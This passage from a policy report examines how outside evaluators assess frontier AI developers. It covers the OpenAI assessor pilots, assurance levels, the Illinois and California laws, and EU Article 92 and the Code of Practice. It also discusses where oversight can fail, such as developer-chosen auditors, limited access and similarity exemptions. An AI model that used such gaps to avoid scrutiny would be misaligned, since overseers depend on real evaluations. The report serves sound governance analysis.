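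Apollo is in a similar position. Its principles warn that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo's resources look adequate, since six people working full time for four months would put in about two person-years of work, nearly four times what METR put into its assessment inside Anthropic. Access is the problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nobody can yet judge how much the findings will influence OpenAI's decisions.

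Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Transluce has such a route, from its contact at OpenAI to executives and the board committee. But its pilot lasts only six weeks, and Transluce could miss a model that OpenAI trains between the pilot and the follow-up.

### How much assurance the pilots can give

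The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January roughly indicate what a reader could conclude from each pilot. In a first-level audit, the auditors accept most of the company's account without checking it. In a second-level audit, they compare practice with policy in sampled areas. Only the upper two levels are meant to expose concealment.

Transluce's six-week assessment belongs at the first level, although access to raw reasoning and internal transcripts will let Transluce check more of OpenAI's account than it could by testing through an API. METR's study of one training run could reach something like the second level for that run, but would provide little evidence about the others.

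Apollo's pilot, as OpenAI announced it, could also approach the second level on its four claims. If Apollo sees only one part of one model's training, its conclusions depend almost entirely on the assumption that this part is typical, and OpenAI chooses the part. None of the pilots could support a third-level conclusion that OpenAI isn't hiding anything, because OpenAI controls which models, records and people the assessors see.

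### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's defenders can cite real concessions. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving the assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

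Critics compare the terms with what Altman said. Von Arx objected to the narrow scopes and said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Her group wrote in a December memo, quoted by Faisal, that Apollo's access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment." Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them, but he thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge.

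The critics are right that access under the current terms is not "employee-like." An employee doing comparable work would not need permission to talk to most colleagues, and Transluce itself rejects the description and has no obvious reason to understate its access. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken its promise, because it calls this arrangement a first phase and has agreed that it intends to give Transluce broader and deeper access in early 2027.

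Faisal reports that OpenAI has also used outside assessors as an argument against government-led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI may be right about the government's capacity, but a regulator weighing that argument should first read Transluce's list of declined requests and find out how much of its four claims Apollo was able to test.

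## Laws that decide who may evaluate: Illinois, California and the European Union

The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic work on terms that those companies offered and can withdraw. Legislators in three places have begun to set such terms. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California will approve evaluators that meet its criteria but won't require anyone to use them. The European Union lets its regulator appoint its own experts. Most leading developers have also promised to have outsiders test their riskiest models.

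Few of these rules are in operation yet. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, but the duty to hire an auditor begins in 2028. California's two laws date from September 9, 2026. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approving evaluators, and until 2029 to open a register of AI auditors. The EU is further along. Its AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules and to appoint experts.

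### Illinois: an audit of the company's own plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It must follow that framework and hire an outside auditor to check that it does.

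The Illinois Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance with only one section, which covers frameworks and published reports. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act, but the requirement leaves out the sections on reporting safety incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers. The auditor may still come across an unreported incident, because the framework has to describe how the company responds to incidents, but the law doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

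The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, so compliance does not show that the model is safe. A developer could set its threshold for help with biological weapons so high that none of its models reached it, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

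METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report went further than an Illinois audit has to. If Anthropic's framework called for its staff survey, an Illinois auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place without checking whether it supported the company's conclusion.

A compliance audit is still useful because companies sometimes depart from their own policies without noticing, as Anthropic did with its automated filters. The company's framework also gives the auditor something definite to check against, which partly answers Cotra's objection that AI companies make no standardised claims.

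Illinois requires more of its auditors than New York City does of hiring-software auditors. They need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. But the state keeps no list of approved auditors. The developer decides whether its auditor qualifies, and the Attorney General can only object afterwards, in court.

Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a "financial interest" in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", but accountants usually take it to mean holdings such as shares and loans. On that reading, a consulting firm could audit a developer that pays it far more for other work. The audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it, so readers might learn of the other work.

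The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one each year. It must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so a developer that expected a bad report could dismiss the auditor before the report arrived and hire another. Nothing in the Act would require it to disclose the change. Prosecutors say Vale replaced its unwilling engineers in much the same way.

### What Illinois officials get to read

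The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. This gives the auditor a stronger position than METR had in its autumn assessment, when Anthropic could decline individual requests. However, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may forbid notes and copies. Without notes or copies, an auditor will struggle to show later what a conclusion was based on. The Act also names nobody to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary.

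Officials get less information than the auditor does. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access to the report, the Act allows it "with redactions", and only the developer has to keep the full version.

Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and the developer must describe and justify them. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, but gave them no express right to obtain one. The Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit.

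This seems a mistake. The state sees conclusions without much of the evidence, roughly as the public did with METR's November assessment, even though the records exemption already protects the developer's secrets.

A favourable audit does not give a developer immunity, but it would probably help one accused of making misleading statements about risk, because the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An unfavourable audit could lead to a penalty, because a developer violates the Act if it fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so a developer may fear the published report more than the fine.

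### California: approval without a duty to use it

*SB 813* (2026), a page on the legislative tracking service GovBuddy, reprints the first of the California laws. The law creates the status of "independent verification organisation" (IVO), which the state's Government Operations Agency will grant to AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk.

An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so the agency will at least see the method before approving the evaluator. When it writes its criteria, the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and its independence, which includes not depending on the company it assesses for operations or management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentation or a cybersecurity lapse.

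An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law gives it no right of access, so it will have to negotiate access with the developer, as Apollo did with OpenAI. Each IVO must report once a year on its methods, governance and funding, but it need not report its findings, so the state won't necessarily see them.

The law states that an audit is not a condition of developing or running an AI system. A developer's reason to pay for one would have to come from customers, insurers or the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

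An early draft offered developers much more than the enacted version. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which keeps the bill's earlier summaries, certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted version, a court can consider how good the audit was. This is the better rule while the methods remain unsettled, though it may leave IVOs short of customers.

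Connecticut is trying something in between. Its pilot will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and companies they verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026).

From January 1, 2029, California's second law will bar anyone not registered with the state from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration mainly identifies the auditor to clients, and only designation as an IVO involves a judgement about expertise.

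Registered auditors may not seek or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. This rule would have forbidden the METR team member's job talks with Anthropic if the autumn assessment had been a covered audit. It probably would not have counted as one, because METR was not checking compliance with state law. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for twelve months after the audit. The summary of the final law includes no such ban, so an auditor can still be lenient in the hope of getting a job there after the audit.

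### The European Union: two routes to an outside evaluator

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It may do so when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic" risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint experts to do the evaluation. They must have relevant expertise, be able to work diligently and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

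Requiring independence from *any* provider is stricter than the American tests, which concern only the company under review. The requirement would exclude a researcher who consults for a competitor. On a strict reading, even METR's free use of several companies' models might count against METR.

The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only arrangement in these laws in which the developer neither picks the evaluator nor can turn them away without penalty. It also comes closest to the bank supervisors Amodei cited.

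But Article 92 permits evaluations without requiring them, so a particular model may never be evaluated. The Commission also has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as everyone else, after excluding those with ties to the industry.

The EU relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for routine testing. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

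Under that chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. An evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk being tested, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The requirement for expertise in the specific risk is the most useful, because an expert in cyberattacks would not qualify to test for biological weapons, whereas the Illinois Act refers only to expertise in "the safety of frontier models".

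The Code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

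Four weeks is a short time, and a developer could write a call with a timetable that no evaluator could meet. However, the developer must justify the missing evaluation in the model report it sends to the AI Office, which could ask to see the call and the replies. Without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could hold up a release indefinitely.

A financial auditor with no suitable expert and no other evidence would have to qualify or disclaim the opinion. Under the Code, by contrast, the company that wants to release the model decides how much the missing evidence matters.

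### The four arrangements compared

| | Illinois audit | California IVO | EU, Article 92 | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges competence | The developer, subject to a later lawsuit by the state | A state agency | The Commission | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on the result | No operational or management dependence; fee can't depend on the result | Independent of every AI provider | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
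| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The company that wants an assessment | The Commission | The developer |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Whatever the company agrees to | The model and, if requested, its source code | Adequate access, information and time |
| Who sees the full report | The developer; officials get a redacted copy | No rule | The Commission | The developer, and the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows |
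| Effect of a favourable finding | No immunity | An audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm | None fixed in advance | None by itself; following the Code helps to show compliance |

### Taking the choice and the fee away from the developer

In every column except Article 92, the company being evaluated can choose and pay its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

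One proposal would divide the work between two bodies. One would decide which evaluators are qualified. The other, a separately governed fund administrator, would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, assign an evaluator to each job and pay for the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. A company could object to its evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

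The administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed stages of the work, whatever they found, so they would not be tempted to exaggerate failures to earn more. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for replication and retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The reserve deserves protection from budget cuts because the Gujarat experiment tested pooled payment only in combination with back-checks.

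A neutral authority would settle disputes over access. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The Illinois Act doesn't mention that result, but its auditors might still be able to reach it, because they must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which allow an auditor to disclaim an opinion.

Some of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite only partly support their argument. Companies listed in the United States must pay fees to the PCAOB, but these fees fund the oversight of auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. A better model is the British financial regulator, which can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense.

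The proposal also needs several institutions that don't exist yet. Chowdhury, who co-wrote it, runs a company that sells evaluation services and so has an interest in the market it would create. The paper argues for extending independent verification from frontier developers to businesses that use AI, but the case for separating payer from evaluator doesn't depend on that extension. A legislature could require the separation for the handful of frontier developers first.

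### One version, one use

Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose, users and operating conditions that the evaluator examined, and should not transfer automatically to another customer or country. They would have an evaluator review the finding again whenever the developer updates the model. If one office used a model to draft emails and another used it to screen job applicants, a favourable finding about the emails would not show whether the model screens applicants well.

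By their count, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a developer could release six between annual Illinois audits. These releases affect a compliance audit less than they affect a test of a model, because the auditor examines how the company behaved over a year. They become a problem if the company cites last year's audit as evidence about this month's model.

The Code's exception for similarly safe models, by contrast, lets an earlier evaluation replace a new one. Without it, evaluators would spend much of their time on trivial updates. But similarity is hard to judge without inside information. METR began to doubt that Opus 4.6 was close enough to Opus 4.5 only after seeing confidential details of the training. An overseer should therefore want an outsider to check the claim of similarity, even when nobody repeats the tests.

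### Whether to license evaluators at all

Without an approval process, anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm. He feels sorry for clients because they "can't really tell who's legitimate", and he would build accreditation first. Established firms gain from rules that keep out weaker rivals, but Brown's description fits the market for bias audits in New York.

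The opposite worry is that licensing will shrink a field that is already too small. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed an earlier version of California's register. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the group was concerned that the industry is still developing and that audits are costly.

California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of the register's cost, based on an earlier draft of the bill, as $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover all of that and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but a university group might give up auditing. With 500 auditors, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000.

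Licensing can also give control of evaluation to the companies it is supposed to check. Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the staff of frontier developers. California's agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The agency could hardly write sensible criteria without these engineers, but they will know which criteria would suit their employers.

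Narrower approvals would reduce both problems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that approval to assess AI tutors would not cover cyberattacks. A small specialist team could then qualify without being able to assess everything, and clients could tell what work an approval covered. They also suggest that the approving body inspect a sample of each evaluator's work, chosen partly at random. California's register will take complaints from the public, but complaints did little to enforce New York's law on hiring software.

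California can tolerate some mistakes in approving evaluators, because those it never approves can still test models. Mistakes would matter more under the federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. If Congress passed it and Illinois judged its requirements at least equivalent to the state's own, developers could follow the federal rules instead. The Department would then decide which evaluators could assess developers for both governments, and a licence that was too easy or too hard to get would affect every large developer at once.
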